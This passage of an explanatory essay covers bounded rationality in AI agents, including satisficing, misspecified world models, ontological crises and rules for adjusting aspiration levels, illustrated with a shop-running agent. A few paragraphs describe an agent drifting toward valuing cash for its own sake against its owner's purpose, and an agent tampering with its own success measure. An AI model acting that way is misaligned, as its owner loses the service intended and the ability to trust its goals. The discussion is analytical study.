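# Bounded rationality in AI agents, and how an imperfect world model changes their goals

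## Bounded agents, world models and four kinds of goal change

Bounded rationality means choosing sensibly within limits of knowledge, time and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it as an alternative to the theory that people always find and take the best option open to them. His encyclopedia entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) names two limits that this theory leaves out, the decision-maker's knowledge and its ability to compute. Both limits apply to software as much as to people, but the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) notes that bounded rationality has stayed largely separate from AI research.

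An AI agent's world model is incomplete and partly wrong, so some of its plans fail. After a failure, the agent may correct the model or change some aspect of its goals. People use "goal change" to mean several very different things, and an inaccurate world model explains some of them much better than others.

### How an agent chooses

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. One example is a program that runs a small shop. Its owner has given it a single final goal, which is a goal it wants for its own sake, of serving as many customers as it can. Here, "wants" means that the program ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, whether or not it feels anything. A utility function expresses this ranking by giving each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. For the shop program, it is the number of customers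 served.

The agent also needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the term is applied to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict actions along with observations, and adopts a broad definition close to the one above. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a measurable definition of a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

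Choice combines the utility function with the world model. Tonight the shop must order either umbrellas or sunglasses for tomorrow, and its model puts the chance of rain at 0.4. Umbrellas would serve 100 customers on a wet day and 10 on a dry one; sunglasses would serve 20 and 60. To get the expected utility of an order, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

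- umbrellas: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46
- sunglasses: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44

So the agent orders umbrellas. If the forecast were 0.3, the figures would be 37 and 48, and the agent would order sunglasses even though its goal was the same.

Most decisions have consequences over many days. The usual way to account for this is to multiply the value of an outcome by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9 a day, 60 customers served two days from now count as 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6, slightly less than 50 served today. The value of a whole plan is the expected total of u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, where each u is the utility of one day. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision-theory textbook, says this form is practical because a designer has to store only the discount factor and one value per state, instead of a value for every possible history.

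### Limits of knowledge and limits of computation

Simon's two limits are easy to confuse, since both lead to bad choices. The textbook gives an example of a purely computational limit, in which someone offers to pay £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 if they are found within ten seconds. Most people know all the arithmetic needed to find the answer (181 and 457) but can't do it in time. They need another half hour rather than more information. The shop has the opposite problem with tomorrow's weather, because the facts it has do not determine the answer, however long it calculates.

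Even a modest number of beliefs can exceed an agent's computational limits. Testing 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency by brute force means checking 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to do this. Agents therefore take shortcuts. Some stop searching once an option meets a set standard, which Simon called satisficing. Others simplify their world model, so their limited computation also limits their knowledge. According to the textbook, an agent with opinions on just 50 logically independent propositions needs more than a quadrillion probabilities to cover every combination, unless its designer assumes that some propositions have no bearing on others. This assumption makes the calculation feasible, but if it is false,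 the agent's world model is wrong.

Knowledge itself can fall short in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The mildest is plain uncertainty, where one of the agent's hypotheses is true but the agent does not know which. The shop considers rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on, and the true probability is on the list. After enough days of observing the weather, the shop will normally identify it.

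An agent's world model is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose the shop's agent considers every possible strength for the effect of weather on sales, but all its hypotheses assume that price has no effect, when in fact customers care about price a great deal. However much sales data it receives, the agent can at best settle on the false hypothesis that fits the data most closely. It could state the true hypothesis, since its records include both prices and sales, but that hypothesis isn't among the ones it considers.

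An agent's ontology, the kinds of things and states that its world model can represent, can also be too coarse to state the truth. Suppose the shop's records have an entry for "customer" but don't distinguish people from purchasing programs that act for them. If the programs buy in a different pattern, the agent cannot represent the hypothesis that would explain its sales. This is also misspecification, because the true hypothesis is missing. It deserves its own name because the agent needs new vocabulary before it can have the new hypothesis, and because a goal written in the old vocabulary may not translate into the new one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes two ways such an agent can become more aware, taken from the economists Karni and Vierø. It can split events that it could already describe (customers into people and programs), or it can add states that its model lacked. Under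 Karni and Vierø's rule, the relative probabilities of the old events carry over. This rule covers beliefs and gives no guidance on a goal phrased in the old terms.

Economists have studied the contrast between uncertainty and misspecification in some detail. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases. Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Under ambiguity, it has several candidate models. Under misspecification, it fears that every candidate is wrong. "Uncertainty" as used above covers risk, and also ambiguity if one of the candidates is correct. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), compares the move from uncertainty to misspecification with the statistician Leonard Savage's older contrast between the small world that a decision-maker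 has spelled out and the grand world that she has not.

For an agent with this fear, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a cautious rule. The agent scores each action by its worst case over all possible models, including those outside its list, with a penalty that makes a model count for less the further it lies from the list. In the shop, shifting the chance of rain by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction reduces the umbrella order from 46 customers to 37, but the sunglasses order only from 44 to 40. A sufficiently wary agent therefore orders sunglasses, again without any change in what it wants. People also seem to treat the three layers differently. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes to each layer separately in three pools of subjects and found distinct behaviour. The cautious rule doesn't protect an agent that has a misspecified model but doesn't suspect it, because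 that agent takes no precautions.

### Why the model cannot be complete

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that a bigger computer would not solve these problems, and it compares two characters to show why. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so an exact model of that world would have to contain an exact model of her. That model would be as big as Emmy is, leaving no room for the rest of the world. Standard Bayesian learning requires even more, because the learner starts with a large collection of complete candidate worlds and uses evidence to eliminate the wrong ones, while Emmy cannot store even one of them in full.

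The argument concerns detailed models. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its world, yet be able to calculate only very roughly what follows from them. They call this logical uncertainty, and here the agent is limited by computation rather than knowledge. This makes little practical difference to the shop, which plans with rough predictions either way.

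Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation, which could be Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white by a fixed rule about their neighbours. However large the agent is, it has finitely many internal states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can never produce. This claim is narrower than Demski and Garrabrant's because it limits what the agent can do without showing that any particular belief of the agent is false, but it rests on explicit definitions.

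Even an agent with unlimited computing power can be unable to model its world. AIXI is a theoretical agent of this kind, and its hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypotheses. Guarantees that assume the true world is among those hypotheses then no longer apply. Ordinary programs can have a similar problem. If the shop predicts its rival by running a copy of the rival's program, and the rival does the same, neither calculation ever finishes.

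An incomplete model can still be good enough. Zhu's example is a model of the atmosphere, which captures what matters for forecasting weather and leaves out the rest. Richens and colleagues put numbers on how good is good enough. They consider an agent that handles goals made up of as many as *n* steps, and whose chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. From the choices of such an agent, they prove, one can read off a world model. For an event whose true probability is *P*, the error of that model is at most

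√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for an event with a probability of one half, but it can reach 0.007 for an event with a probability of 0.001, which is seven times the probability itself. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore have a decent model of common events, but it may know almost nothing about rare ones. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment with fixed laws, which is an easier setting than a real high street.

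### What "goal change" can mean

Suppose the shop has had a bad few months and its owner notices that the agent is behaving differently. Four separate things might have happened.

The agent may have lowered its target. It used to treat 50 customers a day as good enough, but after weeks at 35 it settles for 40. Such a standard is called an aspiration level. The agent still prefers 60 customers to 40, and 40 to 35. Its experience of what the shop can achieve has changed only the point at which it stops looking for something better. A run of good weeks could raise the target again.

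The agent may have given up on umbrellas and be trying batteries. Selling umbrellas was a subgoal, which the agent pursued because it expected this to serve another goal. It switched because it now believes batteries will serve its final goal better. If that belief is wrong, the shop loses some sales and perhaps a product line that would have recovered.

Alternatively, the agent may have had to decide what a customer is. Half the orders now come from purchasing programs, which the owner never mentioned in the instruction. If every buyer counts as a customer, the best plan might be a warehouse with an ordering interface and no front door, but that plan is very bad if only people count. More sales data will not settle this, because the question is what the goal refers to. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms that its new world model lacks. The shop's agent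 is in a small one, because its new model contains people and programs where the old one had only customers. Demski and Garrabrant observe that human values mostly concern things in high-level models, such as tables and chairs, and so survive major changes in physical theory. They leave open what happens when the high-level model itself changes, as it has here.

Finally, the agent may have come to value cash for its own sake, and not just as a way to buy stock. It may behave just as it did before for years, since a shop generally needs plenty of cash to serve many customers. The old and new agents would behave differently on the last day before the shop closes for good, when the old one would spend whatever cash was left on serving the last customers and the new one would keep it. A false belief about what cash can buy does not obviously explain this change, because an agent with that belief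 would still value cash as a means. Demski and Garrabrant describe a different route, in which an agent hands the subgoal of making money to a subsystem that pursues nothing else, and the subsystem's plans then conflict with the agent's own goal.

These changes differ in cause and seriousness. Any agent that learns will adjust its targets and product lines, and the owner can usually let it. If the agent starts to interpret "customer" differently, the owner would want to know before the agent removes the front door. An agent that hoards cash no longer serves the owner's purpose at all. The following sections cover the changes in this order, from targets to final goals.

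Theorists expect an ideal agent to keep its final goal, because it would judge any plan to change that goal by the goal it has now. A shop that aims to serve customers, for example, would reject a switch to aiming at cash, because it would then serve fewer customers. Demski and Garrabrant apply the same reasoning to an agent that could tamper with its own measure of success. If the agent scores the expected results of tampering by its current measure, the plan scores badly.

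## Satisficing, or stopping at the first option that is good enough

To maximise expected utility, the shop has to predict every outcome of every order, assign each a probability and rank them all on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He wanted a procedure that an organism could carry out with the information and computing power it has.

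### The procedure of 1955

Simon begins by reducing the utility function to two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house might count only prices above $15,000 as satisfactory. This threshold is the aspiration level, or target.

The agent then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. It needs to know the possible outcomes of each option, but not their probabilities. Suppose the shop counts any day with at least 20 customers as satisfactory. It rejects umbrellas because it could serve as few as 10 customers with them. With sunglasses it would serve at least 20 in any weather, so it orders them without looking at the forecast. If the chance of rain is 0.4, it will serve 44 customers on average, instead of the 46 it would have served with umbrellas.

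The agent examines its options one at a time and takes the first that meets its target. With a target of 10 customers, both orders would pass, and the shop would place whichever it considered first. With a target of 30, neither would pass. Simon accepted that the rule could allow several choices or none, and he admitted that no theory predicts the sequence in which a chess player considers moves. A house sale is simpler because the buyers arrive in a definite sequence.

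Much of the saving comes from information the agent never gathers. A chess player using this method picks out some positions that are clearly won, finds a move that seems to lead to one of them, and checks the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. A sequence of 16 moves, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ variations, but when Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This estimate is rough, and it depends on chess players being able to recognise enough of the winning positions as winning.

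Satisficing also works when goals have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is. Finding the best job would require her to decide how much salary a mild winter is worth, but she can satisfice by setting a minimum for each goal and taking the first job that meets all three.

One objection is that the house seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon has two replies. Offers often come one after another, so the seller must accept or reject $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer more. And if extra money matters less and less to him as the price rises, a utility function with only two values may approximate his real one well enough. Neither reply helps a seller who has both offers in front of him and a use for the extra money. Even in Simon's own worked example, the seller takes the highest acceptable offer of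 the day, so he still prefers some acceptable offers to others.

If no option is good enough, the agent can lower its target, using rules covered in the next section, or look for new options. Simon calls an organism more persistent if it relies more on finding new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the permitted choices and tried to invent safer ones.

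Simon notes that an agent that finds a passing option is assured of a satisfactory outcome. The agent does not need accurate probabilities for this, but its list of possible outcomes must be complete. The shop's list has two entries, wet and dry. If a burst water main closes the street tomorrow, the sunglasses order may serve nobody, and the agent will have had no warning because its world model did not include a street closure.

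### A forager that needs no map

Simon's 1955 paper covered the decision-maker's limits and left the environment to a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, considers the structure of the environment one of the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. The sequel shows why with the example of an imaginary animal that must find its next meal before it starves.

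The animal lives on a branching network of paths. Each junction has *d* paths leading onward, and a random fraction *p* of the junctions have food. The animal can see *v* moves ahead and can make at most *H* moves between meals. It wanders at random until it sees food, walks straight to it and eats. If time is left over, it rests.

The chance of starvation follows in a few steps. Each move brings *dᵛ* new junctions into view at the edge of the animal's vision. The probability that none of them has food is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *dᵛ* times. Because the animal needs *v* moves to reach food once it has seen it, it can spend only *H* − *v* moves looking. The probability *Q* that it starves before its next meal is therefore

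*Q* = (1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*dᵛ*),

and its probability of survival is 1 − *Q*.

In Simon's example, one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each junction, and the animal can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to look for food. Each move reveals 1,000 new junctions, so it sees 100,000 in total. The formula gives a chance of starvation of about one in 22,000 (Simon gives a rounder figure of one in 10,000). An animal that could see only the junction it stood on would inspect 100 junctions and have about a 1% chance of finding food. Seeing three moves ahead therefore raises the chance of survival from about 1% to more than 99.9%.

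The successful animal only has to recognise food, see a short way ahead and walk towards what it sees. It has no map, no estimate of how common food is and no ranking of meals. It can treat several needs in the same way. An animal that needs both food and water doesn't have to decide how many drinks a meal is worth, as long as it has time to look for each before running out of it. Simon calls these "incommensurable needs" (quoted in Collins, *Simon's Models of My Life*), meaning needs without a common measure.

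The animal's chance of survival depends on both its surroundings and its own abilities. If food is ten times rarer, at one junction in 100,000, and nothing else changes, the chance of starvation before the next meal rises from one in 22,000 to about 37%. If the animal could also see one move further, the chance would fall back to about one in 20,000. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement are important where resources are relatively rare.

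The figures also cover only a single meal. If the chance of starving is one in 22,000 each time, an animal that has to find 10,000 meals has a 37% chance of starving at some point. Simon scattered the food at random, so a cleverer animal had no pattern to learn. If food grew in clusters, an animal that remembered where it had eaten could do much better than one that wandered.

Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in an endless castle where a few of the rooms have a table laid with food. He can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass doors, and finding food takes about three hours of his day. One afternoon he walks away from a good meal because he would prefer white French bread. His daily search then grows longer, although the castle hasn't changed.

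Whether an environment is benign depends on the agent's standard. In the formula, raising the standard has the same effect as lowering *p*, because fewer junctions count as having food. If only one meal in ten satisfied the animal in Simon's example, and it refused the rest even when starving, its risk would rise to the same 37%.

### A threshold that no offer meets

An agent with a good model can work out how high to set its threshold. Suppose the shop is looking for a supplier. Each offer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and looking at each new supplier subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The agent accepts the first offer that reaches a threshold *R*.

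To find the best *R*, consider an offer worth exactly *R* and ask what one more look would add. The next offer beats it with probability 1 − *R*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *R*)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product, (1 − *R*)²/2. Looking again is worthwhile as long as this exceeds the cost, so the best threshold solves

(1 − *R*)²/2 = 0.02,

which gives *R* = 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average. Other thresholds do worse:

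| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average accepted offer | Average value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The best threshold equals the value the agent can expect if it keeps searching. Simon derived the same rule for his house seller in the appendix to the 1955 paper. The lowest price the seller should accept today equals what he can expect to get by waiting and choosing his later prices well.

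Suppose the model is wrong, and real offers run only from 0 to 0.7. No supplier will ever offer 0.8, so the agent searches forever and pays 0.02 for each look. After 50 looks it has spent 1.0, as much as it believed the best possible offer could be worth. It still continues, because stopping wouldn't recover the money and its model still predicts success within another five looks on average. With the correct model, the expected gain from another look is (0.7 − *R*)²/1.4. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives a threshold of about 0.53, which the agent would reach after roughly four looks.

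The agent's false belief about the world has made its target unattainable. Its final goal is unchanged, and it could still find a supplier worth having, but it keeps rejecting offers of 0.6 because it expects better ones.

Underestimating the offers does much less harm than overestimating them. An agent that believes offers stop at 0.7, when they run up to 1, will set its threshold at 0.53 and accept an offer after about two looks. It averages 0.72 after search costs, instead of 0.80. An agent that is unsure how good the offers are therefore has a reason to set its threshold somewhat low.

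An agent that could question its model would soon doubt it, because if offers really ran up to 1, the chance of seeing 20 in a row below 0.8 would be about 1%. But an agent whose only hypothesis is "between 0 and 1" has to treat those 20 offers as bad luck. Simon's seller does better without calculating any probabilities. He starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts until he gets an offer he accepts. He also assumes there is a price at which he can certainly sell by some final date, so his search can't go on forever.

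### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

An agent that uses the threshold of 0.8 behaves just like a satisficer with a target of 0.8, even though the threshold came from a maximisation problem. Many economists have concluded that satisficing is ordinary optimisation once the costs of searching are included. George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) is the classic source for this view. In it, a buyer should keep asking sellers for prices until the expected saving from one more enquiry no longer covers its cost.

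Simon's appendix shows that he knew how to calculate the best threshold, but he objected that the seller usually lacks the information to do it. The seller can use a threshold just by comparing each offer with it, but to calculate the best one he needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers in every later period. Simon adds that an organism usually doesn't know how much time or effort it would take to discover more options, and that it has no weights for comparing goals of different kinds. In his view, satisficing is useful because of this ignorance, so an account that assumes there is none leaves out the problem satisficing is meant to solve.

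The two accounts can lead to different behaviour. If the cost of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.08, an optimiser immediately lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. A satisficer that has adopted a target of 0.8 keeps it until experience gives it a reason to change. After a run of poor offers, an optimiser that is certain of the distribution keeps its threshold, but one that is still learning the distribution lowers it, much as Simon's seller would. An observer who sees only a falling target therefore can't tell whether the agent is an optimiser or a satisficer.

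Stigler's side faces a deeper difficulty, because thinking also takes time and effort. Suppose the agent guesses a threshold of 0.7. In the table, this guess loses slightly less than 0.02, so the agent should calculate the exact threshold only if the time and effort needed are worth less than that. But it learns the size of the loss only by doing the calculation. It could first estimate whether calculating is worthwhile, but the estimate also takes thought, and the agent would then have to decide how much thought to give the estimate. This regress has no natural last step, and finding the best amount of thinking is usually a harder problem than the original one.

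Defenders of optimisation can answer that nobody has to go through these steps. Competition or evolution may have left agents with good thresholds, so that they behave as if they had calculated them. Economists who reason this way have little interest in how people actually decide, and Simon complained in his 1978 Nobel lecture that respected figures such as Milton Friedman had placed the subject outside economics. Simon's remarks on evolution, in the passage that Collins quotes, offer a reply. Under natural selection, survivors need only be fitter than the competitors who lost, so an animal can end up with a threshold that is good enough but far from the best.

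A more practical answer for an artificial agent is to have a programmer calculate the threshold once and reuse it for a million searches. This works well when the searches are similar and the programmer knows what the offers are like. If the programmer believes that offers go up to 1 when they actually stop at 0.7, all million searches fail in the same way. The programmer also has to decide how long to study the offers before writing the program, so the regress moves from the agent to the programmer, who eventually stops thinking without having shown that this was the best time to stop.

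Stigler's account therefore fits an agent that already knows its offers and costs, such as a program that buys the same part from the same suppliers every week. Simon's argument is stronger for an agent that has yet to discover them, because that agent needs at least one rule that it has not optimised. Simon accepted that the two approaches could both apply, since an agent may set its target by a process that is itself rational in some wider sense. He asked only that theorists make clear which level of the process they are describing.

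How an agent sets its threshold affects what we can infer when the threshold changes. If the agent calculates it from its beliefs about offers and costs, a lower threshold means that one of those beliefs has changed. But Simon's house seller can lower his price after a few bad weeks without holding any belief about the distribution of offers.

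## How targets rise and fall with success and failure

Simon's house seller lowers his price because nobody has met it. In the 1955 paper, Simon remarked more generally that an agent's target rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding any. He expected this to help with satisficing both when several options pass, because a rising target leaves fewer, and when none do, because a falling target makes it likely that at least one will.

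Raising or lowering a target after success or failure is the mildest kind of goal change, because the agent still ranks outcomes the same way. But some rules move the target too slowly, and others move it too far.

### Averaging the old target with the latest result

The simplest rule takes a weighted average:

new target = λ × old target + (1 − λ) × latest result.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher λ makes the target change more slowly.

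This rule would rescue the shop's agent from its endless search for a supplier. That agent held out for 0.8 when offers stopped at 0.7, and the offers it sees average 0.35. With λ = 0.9, the first one brings its target down, on average, to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.755. After *n* offers the average target is

0.35 + 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ.

The target falls below 0.7 with the third offer, so from then on some suppliers can meet it. With the ninth offer it falls below 0.53, the best threshold for an agent with the correct model. If the search continued, the target would fall towards 0.35.

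Most searches end well before that. An agent using the rule looks at about nine offers on average and keeps roughly 0.44 after search costs, whereas with the correct model it would keep 0.53. The overshoot matters more if the agent carries its target over from one search to the next, since the target can then settle near 0.35. But an agent with a target of 0.35 accepts every second offer and keeps about 0.49, so the low target only slightly reduces what it keeps.

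The choice of λ is a compromise between lowering the target too slowly and lowering it too quickly. With λ = 0.99, the target falls below 0.7 only after 26 average offers, and by then the agent has spent 0.52 on looking. With λ = 0.5, two average offers lower the target from 0.8 to 0.46, which is already too low.

A more serious fault is that the rule lowers good targets as readily as bad ones. Suppose offers run up to 1, so that 0.8 is the right threshold. Four offers in five will still fall short of it. The agent is right to reject these offers, but the rule averages them into the target, which pulls it down. After ten offers the average target is about 0.6, which would be worth 0.75 to the agent instead of 0.80. The target falls even though the agent has no false beliefs.

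### A realistic target with occasional ambition

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) avoid this fault in *Case-Based Optimization* by averaging the old target with the best average result any option has produced so far. A bad trial of one option then does not lower the target as long as another option has a good record. They call an agent that follows this rule "realistic".

Their agent chooses repeatedly from the same finite list of options. Each option pays a random amount from its own fixed distribution, which the agent does not know. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Before each choice, the agent gives every option a score:

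score = number of times tried × (average result − current target).

An untried option scores zero, and the agent chooses whichever option scores highest. It therefore stays with an option that has beaten its target and tries a new one only when every option it has tried has fallen short.

A realistic target can still leave the agent with a poor option forever. Suppose the shop can put either batteries or lamps in its window, and batteries always bring in 40 customers a day while lamps always bring in 60. The agent starts with a target of 30 and happens to try batteries first. They beat the target, so their score becomes positive while the score for lamps stays at zero. The target then climbs towards 40 but never passes it, so batteries never fall short and the agent never tries lamps.

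To fix this, Gilboa and Schmeidler also make the agent ambitious, so it occasionally sets its target a fixed amount above the best average so far. If it adds 5, its target becomes 45, the score of batteries drops below zero, and the agent tries lamps. Its target then moves towards 60, which is more than batteries can deliver.

The ambitious jumps must never stop, but they must become so rare that their share of all rounds shrinks to zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that under these conditions, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses an option with the highest expected payoff tends to 1 with probability 1. This holds for any starting target and any payoff distributions with a finite mean and variance.

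A very high starting target can replace the jumps, because it makes every option look bad and so leads the agent to try them all. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the starting target needed depends on payoff distributions the agent does not know, and the probability of success is only close to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore consider the jumps more important than a high starting target.

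A high target also works badly if it doesn't adjust to realistic results. If the shop's target stayed at 1,000 customers, batteries would fall short by 960 and lamps by 940. Under the scoring rule, when no option meets the target, the agent tries each one in inverse proportion to its shortfall, so it would choose lamps, the better option, only 50.5% of the time.

The theorem concerns the long run, puts no limit on how long the agent takes to get there, and assumes that the world stays the same. Under these conditions, the result is encouraging for an agent that knows little. Unlike the agent seeking a supplier, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent cannot have false beliefs about the payoff distributions, because it has no beliefs about them.

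The theorem assumes that experience with one option carries no information about the others, which is impractical for an agent with many options. A shop that has tried a price of $20 should not need a separate trial to learn about $20.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar theorem to hold for agents that apply experience with one option to others they judge to be similar. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that in general it does not. When a concave function gives the similarity between options, the agent ends up choosing only options at the edge of the range, such as the lowest or highest price a shop considers. Judging which options are similar is part of modelling the world, so a mistaken model can mislead this agent too.

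### When the losses stay finite

An agent can choose well in the long run and still lose a great deal along the way. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the difference between the total payoff the agent would expect from choosing the best option every time and the total it expects from its actual choices. Without advance knowledge of the payoffs, even a good algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it has no fixed limit.

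In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) found that a satisficing agent can do better if its target is set at the right level. They use the same score as Gilboa and Schmeidler but keep the target fixed, and each option gives a reward of 1 or 0. Their agent explores when its options have fallen short of the target and plays safe when they have passed it. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. With a target of 0.7, both averages are too low and the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent picks the option it has tried less. With a target of 0.3, both averages are above the target and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent picks the option with the longer record, although its average is lower.

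If at least one option's true success rate exceeds the target, this agent eventually chooses only options whose rates exceed it. This guarantees satisficing, but an agent with a low target may still settle for a mediocre option. To keep regret finite, the target must lie between the success rates of the best and second-best options, so that only the best exceeds it.

With such a target, each trial of the best option raises its score on average, while each trial of any other option lowers that option's score. The best option's lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Chance fluctuations in the scores grow only with its square root. The probability of a wrong choice therefore shrinks so fast that the expected number of wrong choices, added up over all future rounds, is finite. For two options whose success rates differ by *g*, with a target halfway between them, regret never exceeds

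*g*/2 + 4σ²/*g*,

where σ² is the larger of the two payoff variances. If the success rates are 0.51 and 0.49, the limit is about 50 successes, however long the agent goes on choosing. If they are 0.501 and 0.499, it is about 500. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi concede that their proof relies on approximations, but regret stayed below the limit in their simulations.

The agent, however, must know where to set its target before it knows which option is best. In one set of simulations, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi gave the agent 100 options with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The two highest rates then differ by only about 0.01 on average, and the target has to fall between them. The researchers acknowledge that having such a target is a type of "cheating" and leave learning it from experience to later work.

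In a bandit problem, a target above both options' success rates is often safer than one below both. Suppose the success rates are 0.9 and 0.6. An agent with a target of 0.5 may settle on the worse option and lose 0.3 in every round from then on. An agent with a target of 0.95 is never satisfied, but its shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.35, so it chooses the better option seven times out of eight and loses less than 0.04 a round. Aiming too high was ruinous in the search for a supplier because the agent earned nothing while it looked, whereas in a bandit problem it earns something on every trial.

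Tamatsukuri and Takahashi show that regret stays finite even if the target varies, as long as it settles inside the gap after a finite time. This result does not apply to Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, because its realistic target approaches the best option's average payoff, which is the upper edge of the gap, and each ambitious jump takes the target above that edge. The share of rounds in which the agent makes mistakes shrinks toward zero, but the total number of mistakes may still grow without limit.

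### Several targets and no exchange rate

All these rules put results on a single scale. Suppose the shop's owner wants 50 customers a day and same-day delivery for 80% of orders, but cannot say how many customers faster delivery would be worth. The agent then has no single number to average.

The economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory for such cases and first published it with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. In it, an agent pursues several goals at once without a utility function to combine them. As Rosenfeld and Kraus describe it in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, the agent sets a target for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. When it can raise a target, it starts with the most urgent goal. It also has a rule for which target to lower if it cannot meet them all.

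Suppose customers are the shop's more urgent goal, and the agent will lower its delivery target first. It checks whether any available action, such as cutting prices by 5% or hiring a driver, would bring in 55 customers while keeping same-day delivery at 80%. If so, it raises the customer target to 55. If not, it tries to raise the delivery target to 85% while keeping the customer target at 50. If it can't meet even the current targets of 50 customers and 80% delivery, it lowers the delivery target to 75%.

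The agent uses its world model to judge what is out of reach. If the model wrongly predicts that a new driver would make no difference, the agent gives up some delivery speed that it could have kept. The false belief lowers the target before the agent has failed, whereas under the averaging rule only results can change a target.

Selten presented the theory as a starting point that experiments would probably change. Rosenfeld and Kraus tested its ideas on more than a hundred programs written by computer science students, whose grades depended on how well their programs performed. In one task the program had to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each shop visit cost 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as a price is 789 or lower, which takes about seven visits on average. In another task the program ran a monopoly for 50 periods, choosing price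 and quality, and could have worked out the two unknown constants from its first two results. Rosenfeld and Kraus report that the overwhelming majority of the programs used boundedly rational strategies, with several elements of Selten's theory. Most of the students did not optimise even though a computer could do the arithmetic, perhaps because they first had to turn a verbal description into equations. The result is evidence about how people design agents, and agents that learn their own strategies might behave differently.

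Firms also have several goals, and different people inside them care about different ones. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The firm tries to meet these targets in a rough order of priority instead of maximising any of them.

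Cyert and March also added the results of comparable firms to the averaging rule. Suppose a shop gives a weight of 0.6 to its old target of 50 customers, 0.2 to its own latest result of 35 and 0.2 to its rivals' result. If the rivals are serving 60, the new target is 49. If they are also down to 35, it is 44. The comparison helps the shop distinguish its own mistakes from a bad season, provided the rivals are comparable. A shop that copies its target from a rival on a busier street will keep missing it for a long time.

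A firm's targets can also hold steady through bad years. In good times a firm pays its members more than is needed to keep them, for instance through generous dividends or wages. Cyert and March called this surplus organisational slack. When results worsen, the firm can cut the slack first and leave its targets unchanged.

### Evidence from the laboratory

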